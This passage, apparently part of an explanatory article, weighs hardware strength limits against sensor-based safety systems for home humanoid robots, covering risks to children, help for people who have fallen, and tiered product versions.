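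A hardware limit also keeps working when a camera misses a child or a hacker takes over the software. Regulators would find it easier to permit stronger robots later, once makers had good evidence from homes, than to recall strong robots that families already owned.

The main argument for stronger robots is that they could help people who cannot do heavy tasks themselves. An older person who falls while alone may lie on the floor for hours, and a robot too weak to lift them can only call someone. A strict force limit could therefore lead to harm itself. A comparison that counts only injuries caused by robots would also miss carers' back injuries.

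A weak robot can still spill boiling water or fall on someone, so limiting its strength does not make it completely safe. Supporters of stronger robots would put more effort into detecting people and controlling force. Nvidia has announced a safety system that interprets sensor data and stops a humanoid when conditions are unsafe. Fort Robotics makes controllers that can combine data from the robot's own sensors and others in the room, so the robot can detect where a person is and in what position. These systems might prevent more accidents than a force limit would, including some falls and burns, but makers have not yet shown how reliably they work in ordinary homes.

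The better choice may differ between households. A couple with a toddler gains little from a robot that can lift 70 kilograms, and it could injure the child. Someone who cannot get out of bed without help may reasonably accept more risk for a stronger machine, particularly if a carer is nearby. Manufacturers could sell weaker and stronger versions of the same robot with different motors, so that a software update could not turn one into the other.
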